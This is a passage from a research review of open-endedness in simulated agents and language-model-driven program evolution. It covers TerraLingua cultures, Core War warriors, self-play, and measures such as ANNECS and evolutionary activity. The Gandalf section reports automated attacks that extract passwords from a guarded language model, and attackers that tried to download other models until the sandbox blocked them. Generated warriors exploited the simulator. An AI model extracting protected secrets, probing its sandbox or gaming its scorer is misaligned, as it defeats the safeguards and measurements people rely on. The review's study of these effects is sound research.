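| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 | 175 |
| Agents cannot see existing artefacts | 2,251 | 3.29 | 51 |
| Prompt gives only the rules | 1,590 | 2.33 | 152 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps, not just one | 755 | 2.84 | 200 |
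| As above, with plentiful food | 419 | 3.70 | 102 |

When prompted to create, agents produced 9.62 artefacts each but neglected to eat, and the population died out after 108 steps on average.

*TerraLingua* concludes that culture accumulates when agents can read one another's artefacts. The second row supports this, because those populations had shallow lines of descent even though they survived longest, so lack of time can't be the reason. The paper also argues that a longer memory does not help culture develop. But the agents with 20 steps of memory and scarce food produced the deepest lines, although their populations survived less than half as long as the standard ones.

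The reported customs include survival guides that agents extended over time, schemes for sharing energy, and path markers that other agents used to find food. Late in one run, an artefact contained an order for everyone to report to a "command hub". Other agents responded with manifestos for independence, and a later order included a threat of destruction. The order gave the meeting place as (0,6), which in TerraLingua means six cells north of the agent using the coordinates, so the location changed whenever a reader moved. *TerraLingua* claims that such artefacts strongly influenced groups, but it does not report how many agents obeyed.

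Some of the evidence also depends on how the observer defined communities. On average, 41 per cent of agents in an artefact's own community read it, compared with 6 per cent of those outside. But the observer identified communities partly from meetings and exchanges of artefacts, so it had already grouped agents that were likely to find the same texts. The researchers report comparing the AI Anthropologist with human assessments, but they don't give the results.

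### Recalled culture

The agents' language model learned from human writing, which is full of constitutions, wikis and calls for freedom. Agents greeted one another and offered to cooperate at the first step, before anything had happened between them. The prompt also listed cooperating, competing and fighting among the things they might do. The version without these suggestions still produced deep lines of descent, so the suggestions weren't essential to that result, but that version still used a model trained on human writing.

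Some artefacts in TerraLingua seem to copy the form of a human institution without its function. One described an "Energy Sharing Hub" and gave instructions for activating it to transfer 10 units of energy. Artefacts contain only text, so the hub couldn't transfer anything.

Every agent also runs the same model, so two may behave alike even if neither has influenced the other. The AI Anthropologist recorded cultural norms most often when agents could not see artefacts. *TerraLingua* suggests that agents passed these norms on through messages, but their shared training could produce the same result.

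The model was the same whether or not agents could see artefacts, so its training alone does not explain the difference between 51 and 175 links. The training data also could not have included where food lay in a particular run. The path markers are therefore better evidence than the manifestos that knowledge passed between agents, although the idea of leaving markers may have come from training.

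A stronger test would be to look for arbitrary conventions, such as which of two meaningless symbols marks a food store. If separate runs with the same model settled on different symbols and newcomers adopted the local one, recall alone could not explain the difference. TerraLingua suits this test because its agents live for at most 100 steps, so a convention that lasted through an average standard run would persist through at least 16 complete changes of population.

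## Language models that invent strategies for Core War and other games

Some researchers now use language models to write the players in a simulated contest. The model writes a program, a simulator runs it against opponents, and selection keeps the programs that do well. Success is easier to measure here than in TerraLingua, where other language models judged the agents' culture. But a model trained on text about a game may repeat strategies that people worked out long ago. Core War is a clear example, because people have been writing programs for it, and guides to writing them, since 1984.

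### Imps and gates

In Core War, two or more short programs, called warriors, share one circular memory, usually of 8,000 cells. Each cell holds one instruction in Redcode, a simple language. The simulator loads the warriors at random positions, and they take turns running one instruction each. Code and data share the same memory, so a warrior can overwrite any cell, including an opponent's code. Tierra's parasites could run other programs' code but not change it.

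A process is a point in memory where a warrior is running. It dies when it reaches a DAT instruction. Empty cells also contain DAT instructions. A warrior can start extra processes, which share its turns, and it loses when all its processes have died. The last warrior running wins, and those still running at the time limit draw.

The best-known simple warrior, the Imp, is the single instruction MOV 0, 1. Addresses count from the current cell, so this copies the Imp into the next cell. Its process then moves to that cell and runs the copy, which repeats the step. According to a beginners' guide by Ilmari Karonen, an Imp rarely wins because an opponent whose code it overwrites starts running the Imp's instruction and becomes an Imp too, which leads to a draw.

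Morrell, in *My First Corewar Book*, describes a counter called the Imp Gate, which is also one instruction long. It jumps back to itself forever and, each time, subtracts 1 from the second number in a cell ten places earlier. That cell is the gate:

| Who has just moved | Cell before the gate | Gate | Where the Imp's process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | MOV 0, 1 | DAT 0, −5 | Before the gate |
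| Imp | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 1 | On the gate |
| Imp Gate | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 0 | On the gate |
| Imp | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 0 | Past the gate, on an empty cell |

At the third step, the subtraction turns "copy this to the next cell" into "copy this to the same cell". The Imp no longer copies itself into the cell ahead, so on its next turn it runs an empty cell and dies.

The Imp Gate never attacks, so Morrell rates it excellent against imps and extremely poor against everything else. Players eventually found a way through it with 24 imp processes in three linked groups. Two groups copy their instruction 2,668 cells ahead, and the third copies its instruction 2,667 cells ahead. When the first two groups hit the gate, it lowers the 2,668 in their instruction to 2,667. They die, but they leave behind the instruction the third group needs to get past.

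Larger warriors have similar relationships. Bombers scatter DAT instructions through memory, replicators fill it with copies of themselves, and scanners search for the enemy before attacking. Roughly speaking, bombers beat scanners, scanners beat replicators and replicators beat bombers.

### A growing list of opponents

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model to evolve warriors. They took the name from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting just to hold their place among others that are adapting too. The algorithm works as follows:

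1. A run starts with one warrior, written by a person, as the only opponent.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors or rewrites existing ones. Its prompt contains a Redcode manual and several sample programs, but no battle results.
3. The simulator tests each new warrior in 20 battles from random starting positions.
4. A MAP-Elites grid keeps the best warrior found for each combination of two features: how many processes it starts and how much of the memory it uses. The algorithm picks warriors from this grid for the model to rewrite.
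5. At the end of the round, the best warrior joins the list of opponents, and the search starts again from the champions so far. Older champions never change.

In a battle of N warriors lasting T steps, the survivors at each step share N/T points equally. Suppose three warriors fight. One dies halfway through, another after three-quarters of the time, and the third survives:

| Warrior | First half | Third quarter | Last quarter | Total |
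|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies halfway | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dies after three-quarters | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Survives | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.625 |

A warrior's score rises while it stays alive and whenever another warrior dies, no matter who killed it. The score doesn't favour any particular tactic, such as bombing or copying. The team had to patch the simulator because some generated warriors exploited it, for example by making numbers grow extremely large.

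For comparison, Kumar and colleagues ran a single round of the search against each of 294 human warriors separately:

| Warriors | Human warriors they beat |
|---|---|
| One warrior written without any search, on average | 1.7% defeated |
| The best of eight attempts, taken together | 22.1% defeated by at least one |
| All the evolved warriors, taken together | 89.1% defeated by at least one; 96.3% defeated or tied |
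| One evolved warrior, on average | 27.9% defeated or tied |

The search could find a counter to almost any opponent, but the counter usually worked against few others, as with the Imp Gate. If the set of opponents is fixed, the search can succeed by exploiting their particular weaknesses, after which further changes bring no gain. Digital Red Queen fixes the set only within a round and then adds the winner to it, so the next warrior also has to cope with the strategy that just won. Each new opponent matters less as the set grows, because the tenth is only one of ten.

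### More general warriors

The main experiment had 96 runs, each starting with a different human-written warrior. Kumar and colleagues tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors from public collections and defined a champion's generality as the share it defeated or tied. Some of the 96 starting warriors may also be among the 317, but each run started with only one, so the overlap can affect at most one of a champion's 317 results.

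Average generality rose from round to round, even when each new warrior faced only the latest champion. One champion, Spiral Bomber Optimized v22, defeated 80 per cent of the human-written warriors and tied 4 per cent, but the researchers chose it as an example of a strong warrior, so it may not be typical.

Later champions also benefited from more search, since each round built on earlier winners. The single-round comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing the opponents. One could measure this by running a search with the same total number of battles against a fixed panel of human-written warriors, then testing the result on warriors outside the panel.

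The longer list reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles among the champions but didn't eliminate them. With a list of ten, there were 77 per cent fewer cycles than when each warrior faced only the latest champion.

When the team replaced the grid with a single cell, so that only the best warrior survived, the search did significantly worse, especially in later rounds. With the full grid, warriors that started many processes generally scored best, since an opponent has to stop every process to win. Among warriors with few processes, those that spread over more memory did better.

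### Convergence in results but not in code

Champions from separate runs behaved more alike as the rounds went on. *Digital Red Queen*, Sakana AI's summary of its work with MIT, compares this to birds and bats evolving wings separately.

Kumar and colleagues measured behaviour as a list of 317 scores, one for each battle against a human warrior. Over the rounds, these lists became more similar across the 96 runs. Each run's champions also changed less from one round to the next, though this is partly to be expected when each new opponent makes less difference. The convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. The fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

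The measure records which opponents a warrior beats and how quickly, but not how it wins, so a bomber and a replicator with the same results would count as identical. Success alone can also make results more alike, since warriors that beat every opponent quickly all score close to the maximum. In a simple model that counts only wins and losses, and where each champion beats each opponent independently with probability p, the variance per opponent is p(1 − p), which is 0.20 at a 28 per cent win rate, 0.25 at 50 per cent and 0.16 at 80 per cent. In this model, success alone would reduce the spread only after the average champion was winning more than half its battles.

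The code did not converge. The researchers compared programs using text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to pieces of text so that similar texts get similar lists. The spread of these embeddings across runs stayed about the same. Embeddings measure program similarity imperfectly because they can reflect names and comments as well as instructions. But they do contain information about what the code does, since a linear formula based on them explained 44 per cent of the variation in generality among warriors held back for testing.

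All 96 runs used the same language model and prompt, so the convergence could also come from the model's own tendencies. These may have gained influence over the rounds as the human warrior that made each run different lost it. If that were the whole explanation, the code should probably have become more alike as well. Repeating the experiment with several models would be a stronger test.

### Programs that play tag

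Six months before Digital Red Queen, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, had used large pretrained models to write programs for both sides of a contest. They compared three methods with a baseline in which the model received no scores:

| Method | What the model sees | What the system keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop (baseline) | An earlier program | One program per side |
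| Vanilla self-play | Both current programs and the result of their match | One program per side |
| Novelty search | Programs from both sides, a match result and similar programs, with a request for something different | Every program that it judges new |
| Quality-diversity | The same as novelty search | Every new program, and the better of any two similar ones |

Like MAP-Elites, the quality-diversity method keeps an archive of varied programs, but it doesn't use a grid. It turns each new program into an embedding of 64 numbers and finds the closest programs in the archive. The language model then judges whether the new program is really different from them. If it is, it enters the archive whatever its score. Otherwise, it replaces its closest neighbour only if it scores higher. A weak but unusual program can therefore survive and later help the model write a better one. Researchers don't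 have to choose the features in advance, but they do have to rely on the embedding and the language model to identify which programs are different.

In the first game, Car Tag, a fast pursuer with a wide turning circle chases a slower evader that can turn freely. Each method started with one simple program per side and produced 250. Some pursuers predicted the evader's path with a Kalman filter, a standard way of estimating motion from noisy measurements. Others searched through possible moves, as a chess program does. Some evader programs defined imaginary objects to hide beside or avoid.

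In a tournament of the best programs, every method produced pursuers that matched or beat the human-designed ones. The best evaders from vanilla self-play and quality-diversity matched the best human design. Only quality-diversity was strong in both roles, but that advantage could have been due to chance.

Dharna and colleagues also scored each method on variety. They used embeddings to sort all the programs into a map of 625 cells, gave each cell the score of its best program, and averaged over all the cells, counting empty ones as zero. A method that fills 100 cells with programs scoring 0.5 gets 0.08, while one that fills ten cells with programs scoring 0.8 gets about 0.013. Quality-diversity had the highest average, but the test is not fully independent, because the map used the same kind of embedding that quality-diversity uses to decide which programs to keep.

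### A game of guarded passwords

The second game, Gandalf, involves language rather than movement. An attacking program tries to get a secret password out of a language model protected by one of seven increasingly strict defences. These are the median success rates over four runs:

| Method | Levels 1–2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity | 100% | 70% | 70% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
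| Novelty search | 100% | 25% | 80% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Vanilla self-play | 100% | 70% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Open loop | 100% | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Level 7 combines the guards from levels 3 to 6, and no single attacker could get past all of them. Some attackers tried to download other models to help them, but the isolated test environment blocked this.

The researchers then had the methods write new defences. Within ten attempts, each method, including the open-loop baseline, had stopped all 18 strong attackers chosen for the test. Dharna and colleagues suggest that automated self-play would probably fix weaknesses as soon as it found them. The test doesn't establish that, because the 18 attackers couldn't respond to the new defences. KataGo's defenders also stopped known attacks but lost to newly trained ones.

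### What the models already knew

GPT-4.1 mini could have learned about bombing, copying and scanning from public guides such as Morrell's, and the prompt included sample warriors. The names of its warriors, such as "Spiral Bomber", use human players' terms. One of its warriors, Ring Warrior Enhanced v9, combines copying with bombing. Human players already commonly combined tactics when Morrell wrote that the most successful imp warriors mainly used a conventional attack and kept their imps as a backup.

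However, a warrior that the model wrote without any search defeated only 1.7 per cent of human warriors on average, so the model could not simply produce strong programs from memory. This suggests that the model supplied familiar ideas, often badly carried out, and that selection found versions and combinations that worked. This process can still produce new programs, but they are weaker evidence of new strategies than Tierra's parasites, which arose from random errors.

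Car Tag has a similar problem. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the open-loop baseline did well at pursuit because textbooks and public code contain many suitable methods. In Gandalf, the baseline failed on the harder levels, which they take as a sign that the solutions were probably not in the model's training data. But the other methods also received feedback about which level they were failing. A model may not produce a useful trick from its training data until it receives feedback about the obstacle, so feedback can improve recall as well as invention.

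More direct feedback doesn't guarantee that a model will invent a good counter-strategy. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) let models revise Core War programs between rounds after reading records of earlier battles. In one test, three models could also read their opponent's previous code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at it in 99 per cent of rounds and won 53 per cent, slightly fewer than without access. GPT-5 looked at it in 13 per cent and won 75 per cent.

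Yang and colleagues also had models climb a ladder of 264 human-written warriors. GPT-5 mini got furthest, reaching number 260, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 205. The models could rewrite their programs for each opponent, so no single program necessarily beat 260 warriors. These models are all from 2025. Current ones may do better, but they may also have been trained on more text about Core War.

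Several controls would help show whether the language model invents strategies or recalls them. The simplest is to replace the model with random changes to the code and allow the same number of battles. Kumar and colleagues note that their algorithm can run this way, though they expect it to be far slower because most random changes produce programs that don't work. If the random version eventually converged on the same results, the convergence would be due more to the game than to the model. Removing the sample programs from the prompt would show how much they contributed, and comparing each champion's instructions with those of published warriors would reveal close copies.

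A stricter test would change the rules so that familiar strategies fail. For example, if every copy took effect one turn late, an Imp would die on its second turn, because its process would reach the next cell before the copy did. The prompt could state the new rule, and researchers could count how often the model still proposed Imps. A warrior that succeeded under the new rules might still use an old idea, but the model couldn't have copied it whole from a guide to the ordinary game.

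## How emergence and open-endedness are measured

When agents compete, their reward can stay level or fall while their behaviour changes completely. Suppose the hiders in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game stay out of sight for 60 per cent of the 144 scored steps, which earns each of them about 29 points. The seekers then learn to use ramps, which cuts the hiders' time out of sight to 40 per cent and their score to about −29. When the hiders learn to lock the ramps, they return to 60 per cent and their original score, although both teams have learned something new. Reward can also rise without any new strategy, when agents carry out an old one more accurately. Tierra has no reward to measure.

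### Ratings, counts and transfer tests

Elo ratings, which come from chess, reduce each player's results to one number. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 200 gives 0.76. After each game A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score and K is a constant. With K at 32, a 100-point favourite gains about 12 points by winning and drops about 20 by losing.

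Ratings can show progress that reward in self-play doesn't show, because a policy that beats its predecessors gets a higher rating than they do. But one number per player can't represent a cycle. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even contest between any two of them, although one always wins. Ratings also depend on who else is in the pool, so they can change even when the players don't. If a second copy of scissors joins, rock wins two of its three games and ranks first, while paper wins only one and ranks last.

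Long chains of versions cause a similar problem. If each new version scores 0.64 against the one before, it gains 100 points, and the 21st version ends up 2,000 points above the first. Elo then predicts that the 21st would win almost every game against the first, even if the two have never played each other. Playing every version against every other would reveal any cycles, but not a weakness like KataGo's, which only an opponent from outside the pool exposed.

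A rating also doesn't show what the agents are doing differently. Counts of object use are better for this. In hide-and-seek, a sudden rise in the number of locked ramps showed when ramp defence began. But researchers have to guess beforehand which objects matter, and they still have to watch the game to tell some strategies apart. For example, the total distance that boxes move doesn't show whether a seeker is dragging a box or riding on it.

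Transfer tests check whether a skill works outside the setting where the agent learned it. Hide-and-seek training helped agents little on most of their transfer tests. Transfer results are hard to interpret on their own, because an agent can fail when it has a real strategy that depends on its original surroundings, and it can do well through general familiarity with objects and rooms.

### Evolutionary activity and its shadow

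For evolving populations, Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, used persistence as a sign of usefulness. The researcher chooses what to track, such as genes, whole genomes or traits, and gives each of these components a counter. In the simplest version, the counter aᵢ goes up by 1 in every generation in which component i exists, and no longer counts once the component dies out. If D is the number of components alive at the time, the mean cumulative activity is

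Ā = (sum of all aᵢ) / D

This is how it works for three invented traits over four generations:

| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter for trait A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Counter for trait B | – | 1 | – | – |
| Counter for trait C | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| Diversity (D) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cumulative activity | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Mean cumulative activity | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
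| New activity, threshold 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A useless trait can also persist by luck. To find out how long luck lasts, researchers run a neutral "shadow" of the experiment. It has the same births and deaths at the same times, but the program chooses at random which individuals reproduce and die. Comparing the counters in the two runs gives a threshold, above which a trait has more probably survived because it helped. The table assumes a threshold of 2. New activity then adds up the counters of traits that have only just reached the threshold, and divides by D:

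A_new = (sum of aᵢ that lie in a narrow band above the threshold) / D

Trait A crosses the threshold in generation 2 and trait C in generation 4, so each contributes 2/2 = 1 in the generation when it crosses. Trait B disappears too soon to count.

Mean activity alone would be a poor test of open-endedness. In a population that never changed again, every counter would still gain 1 each generation, so the mean would rise forever. Researchers usually call evolution unbounded only if new activity stays positive and either diversity or mean activity keeps growing. Bedau and colleagues found that cumulative activity tended to increase in the fossil record but not in the artificial systems they tested.

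Random noise is a useful check on any measure of open-endedness because its constant novelty is never interesting. If every generation consisted of random new traits, none would last longer than traits do in the neutral shadow model, so new activity would be zero.

The method still has weaknesses. A harmless mutation can spread because it sits in a successful genome, and its counter will then look like evidence of selection. A shadow also drifts away from the population it is supposed to match, so some researchers periodically reset it to the real population. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) objects that the choice of components is arbitrary and that a component can change its function. In Avida, for instance, instructions that first served a simpler function later became part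 of EQU. A counter tracking those instructions would have kept rising by 1 and missed the change.

### Lineages, courses and images

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox*, offer a set of measures for four commonly accepted signs of open-ended evolution. These measures use ancestry to filter out noise. An organism counts only if it still has living descendants a fixed number of generations later. If Pₜ is the set of different kinds that pass this filter at time t, the measures are, in outline:

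| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Change | number of kinds in Pₜ but not in Pₜ₋₁ | How much differs from the last sample |
| Novelty | number of kinds in Pₜ but in no earlier sample | How much has never appeared before |
| Complexity | highest complexity of any kind in Pₜ | How complex the most complex survivor is |
| Ecology | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of kind i | How many kinds coexist, and how evenly |

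A population that cycles through rock, paper and scissors shows why change and novelty need separate measures. Its change score is 1 at every sample, but its novelty score falls to zero after the first cycle. The last measure is ln 2, or about 0.69, for two equally common kinds and about 0.33 for a split of 90 to 10.

The filter removes most random mutants because their lineages soon die out. The results still depend heavily on how a kind is defined. If every difference between genomes made a new kind, mutations with no effect would count as novelty forever. López-Díaz and colleagues object that some of these measures make sense only in Avida. That seems too strong for change and novelty, which need only family records and a rule for telling kinds apart. Complexity is harder to measure in other systems because the researcher must find out which parts of an organism matter, as Lenski's team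 did by disabling instructions one at a time.

ANNECS, which Wang and colleagues introduced with Enhanced POET, counts problems instead of organisms. The name stands for the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved:

ANNECS(t) = number of courses created by time t that were neither too easy nor too hard when they appeared, and that some walker eventually solved

If a run creates ten courses, but three are too easy for an existing walker and no walker ever crosses two others, its ANNECS is 5. Impassable random terrain therefore doesn't raise the count. A count that keeps rising shows that the system is still making problems it can learn from. However, a slightly higher stump counts as much as a new kind of obstacle, so a system could raise its ANNECS faster simply by increasing difficulty in smaller steps.

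Other researchers have tried to measure novelty from pictures. ASAL, short for Automated Search for Artificial Life, is a 2024 method that uses CLIP, a neural network trained to match images with text. The method compares images by their embeddings, as Kumar and colleagues did with Core War programs. Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, adapted its novelty score as follows:

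score = 1 − (highest similarity between the frame at time T and any earlier frame)

If the similarities to three earlier frames are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, the score is 0.05. Only the closest match counts, so a pattern that changes slowly scores low even if it ends up far from where it started. Television static should also score low because, although no two frames are identical, a network trained to match pictures with captions probably represents them all in much the same way.

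Baid's team used Lenia, a simulated world in which smooth patterns grow and move. They searched for rules that made the pattern resemble a phrase such as "a caterpillar". A second model was then shown the result and generated a new phrase, and the search continued from there. Across nine starting phrases, with eight rounds each, the score averaged 0.052 and rose by 0.009 from the first round to the last, with a standard error of 0.004. The gain was small, two of the nine runs got worse, and a t-test on the nine published differences falls just short of the usual 5 per cent threshold. The last round had also received eight times as much searching as the first. A control that kept the original phrase throughout would show whether the new phrases made the difference. When the search had to satisfy all the earlier phrases as well as the new one, the gain was 0.002, which is statistically indistinguishable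 from zero.

### Two definitions

These measures all stand in for open-endedness without defining it. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it relative to an observer who watches a system produce a series of artefacts. These can be anything from aircraft designs to successive versions of a policy. After seeing the first t artefacts, the observer tries to predict artefact T and makes an average error of ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

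- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

In other words, something harder to predict is always still to come, and seeing more artefacts always helps. Here are some invented errors that fit:

| Artefacts seen | Error on artefact 4 | Error on artefact 5 | Error on artefact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
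| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Errors rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability.

Static fails the first condition. An observer can learn that all pixel values are equally likely, but after that, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that someone keeps switching to new, arbitrary patterns of noise. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the old channels don't help predict the next one, so this system fails the second condition.

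Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. By this definition AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was open-ended for expert players, who could learn from each version and still lose to the next. An observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in it, and an average player would at some point stop learning from it. It also depends on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues judge that AdA, the successor to the XLand agents, was open-ended for about a month of training, after which novelty began to level off. A system can also meet the definition without having explored its whole problem. Hughes and colleagues cite the simple strategies that beat superhuman Go programs.

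Zhu and Van Roy object that a system can keep producing novel and learnable policies without getting any better at anything. Their 2026 definition instead requires useful knowledge to keep growing in proportion to the number of choices. They measure that knowledge by the "bit-equivalent". If an environment has unknown properties θ and the agent chooses an action A, the bit-equivalent of an average reward ρ is

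B(ρ) = the smallest possible I(θ; A) among ways of choosing A that earn at least ρ on average

I(θ; A) is the mutual information, which measures how closely the choice of action depends on the true state of the environment.

This definition excludes static, which carries no information about θ, as well as information that is true but useless. For example, if each of ten slot machines always pays its own fixed amount, a number with endless random decimals, one pull reveals an infinite amount of information about that machine. But identifying the best of the ten never takes more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so the bit-equivalent can't exceed that.

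Zhu and Van Roy also construct an environment that does qualify as open-ended. The agent can switch on any finite number of features from an infinite list. Each feature adds a hidden amount to the reward, on average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so switching features on at random loses points on average. An agent that knows the values of 100 features and switches on only the positive ones can expect about 8.3 points, and one that knows 1,000 can expect about 83. A second version, in which the reward is always 0 or 1, is still open-ended. Its average reward can't exceed 1, so it must eventually look almost flat while the agent's knowledge keeps growing.

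This is a precise answer to the problem with reward, but so far only for agents that make repeated choices in an environment that doesn't react to them. No one knows how to calculate the bit-equivalent for hide-and-seek. The 2024 definition covers far more systems but leaves the choice of observer open.

### The dispute over measuring it

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argue that attempts to quantify open-endedness miss the point. Any measure relies on a model of what the system can do, and an open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model. *Open-Endedness*, an earlier paper on definitions, distinguishes three kinds of novelty. Variation is novelty within the current model, innovation changes the model, and emergence changes the concepts from which people build models. In POET, for example, a higher stump is variation. A moving platform would be innovation, and POET's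 original measure of novelty would not register it.

A fixed measure can also give a high score to dull behaviour. In 2019 Arend Hintze published a model in which agents start at the centre of a grid and follow a genome of left, right and forward moves. Agents earn more points for crossing squares that fewer other agents cross. The compressed size of the genomes grew exponentially, and so did the differences between runs. Hintze claimed that the model met all the proposed requirements for open-ended evolution, although he agreed that the agents' behaviour was underwhelming. Random noise also scores highly on compressed size. A thousand random choices among three moves can't be compressed below about 198 bytes on average, while a thousand forward moves compress to almost nothing. The entropy measure used to detect replicators in random soups avoids this problem because it gives random bytes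 a score of zero.

Hintze concluded that the field needed better definitions of complexity and diversity more than it needed open-endedness as a goal. Taylor, in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, disputes that the model met the requirements and argues that it is dull because each gene stands directly for one action, so evolution can produce longer paths but never a new kind of action. In Sims's creatures and in hide-and-seek, by contrast, physics determines the results of an agent's actions, which leaves room for new uses of the same basic forces.

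Hughes and colleagues reply to Stepney and Hickinbotham that open-endedness becomes measurable once the observer is fixed. Experimenters could test how well people predict the system, or use language models as judges. Because the observer keeps learning, the measure isn't tied to the observer's initial model, which answers part of the objection. However, the observer must decide how to score its own errors before it knows anything about the system. Otherwise it could make any system look open-ended by ignoring what the system produces. With the scoring rule fixed in advance, the observer will never count new behaviour in features that the score leaves out. A system can also meet the formal conditions after the additional surprise has become negligible, because errors of 1.9, 1.99, 1.999 and so on never stop rising.

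In practice, the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Stepney and Hickinbotham applied general measures to eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which parasites and their hosts evolve, and then designed specific measures for the innovations they found. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) accept the need for both kinds in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*. In the same issue, Alastair Channon presents a test procedure that combines five methods to look for continuing adaptive novelty and growing complexity. Bedau, also in that issue, complains that the field has few agreed examples of open-ended evolution on which to try its measures.

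López-Díaz's team present their measure more modestly, as a sign of one aspect of open-endedness. It rises when a simulated network moves among several repeating patterns and stays in each for a while. It is zero for a network stuck in one pattern and vanishes for pure noise, which never settles into any. Their version can't detect a change in which variables matter, because those are fixed at the start. General measures like this one are useful for finding when something changed in a run, but working out what changed takes a closer look at the system.

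### What a convincing report should contain

A single run can show that a behaviour is possible, but repeated runs with different seeds are needed to estimate how often it occurs. Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 37 per cent, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. Ten successes in ten runs raise that figure to 74 per cent. Individuals within one population share ancestors and surroundings, so they are not a substitute for repeated runs. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (Lorantos and Spector, 2025) compared two ways of selecting Lenia patterns, with 50 runs of each. The results differed by about 1 per cent on each of three measures, and all three differences were statistically significant. With about 1,000 patterns per run, a test that treated every pattern as independent would have about 50,000 observations per method instead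 of 50, and differences too small to matter could be significant.

Researchers who choose settings to maximise the measure they report should test the result on new runs. López-Díaz and colleagues compared mechanisms using the best settings found for each. Averaging over 1,000 networks limited the effect of luck, but mechanisms with more adjustable settings had more chances to do well.

Any claim about causes requires ablations, including the Avida result that rewarding simpler functions helped EQU evolve. A good ablation removes one thing at a time, whereas removing the walls from hide-and-seek changes more than one.

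A neutral control shows what would have happened without selection or learning. In JaxLife, a shadow run with randomly chosen parents would have shown how much mutation alone raises the agents' sensitivity to messages. For agents that learn from reward, an equivalent control would be to train them for just as long with rewards taken from unrelated episodes, then apply the same measures.

Finally, researchers should write down what they expect before the run, including which measure will change and in which direction. Lorantos and Spector's method slightly increased diversity and slightly reduced complexity. They interpreted the increase as greater exploration and the decrease partly as the avoidance of "trivial complexification". That may be right, but a rise in complexity could just as easily have been interpreted as success. Researchers can't list every strategy that agents might find,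 but they can predict what a rule change will prevent. For instance, someone might have predicted that hiders in the single-room version of hide-and-seek would have no defence against ramps if they couldn't lock them. The hiders took the ramp into the room with them, and a written prediction would have shown that this was a surprise.

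## Where the surprises came from

Sims's falling towers came from a weak scoring rule, and his twitching swimmers came from an error in the simulated physics. Other surprises came from a faulty test or from competition with opponents, and some were legitimate solutions that the researchers had overlooked.

| Surprising result | What earned reward or offspring | Where the surprise entered | What the researchers did |
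|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's land creatures fell over instead of walking | Average speed | Score | Fixed it by letting creatures collapse first |
| Sims's swimmers twitched themselves forward | Speed through the water | Simulator | Fixed it with more accurate physics |
| Avida organisms stopped copying themselves in Ofria's test | Copying quickly outside the test | Test | Fixed it with a third design |
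| Avida lineages reached EQU through harmful mutations | Copying, with extra processor time for logic functions | Overlooked solution | Learned from it: a later study blocked harmful mutations |
| Tierra's parasites ran other programs' code | Survival and copying | Opponents | Kept and studied them |
| Random programs produced replicators more often without mutation | No score | Overlooked solution | Learned that mutation wasn't necessary |
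| Hiders ran away forever behind a wall | Staying out of sight | Simulator, which had no boundary | Fixed it with walls and a penalty |
| Seekers rode on boxes | Seeing the hiders | Simulator, under pressure from opponents | Kept it |
| A sumo wrestler sidestepped a charging opponent | Winning | Opponents | Kept it |
| A POET walker trained on stumps replaced a croucher on flat ground | Moving forward without falling | Overlooked solution | Learned from it: they tested training without transfers |
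| JaxLife agents made stripes of fertile ground | Survival and copying | Unclear, since fertilising was a built-in action | Reported it |
| Farming never took hold in groups of more than about five | Eating | Other agents | Learned from it: they let successful agents multiply |
| Core War programs made numbers grow extremely large | Outlasting other programs | Simulator | Fixed it with a patch |

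Researchers fixed the flaws in scores and tests, and most of those in simulators, but generally kept behaviours that arose in response to opponents. Their choices depended as much on the purpose of the experiment as on the behaviour itself. Tierra's parasites and Sims's swimmers both exploited something the program allowed, but Ray wanted to see what would evolve, while Sims was trying to evolve creatures that could swim.

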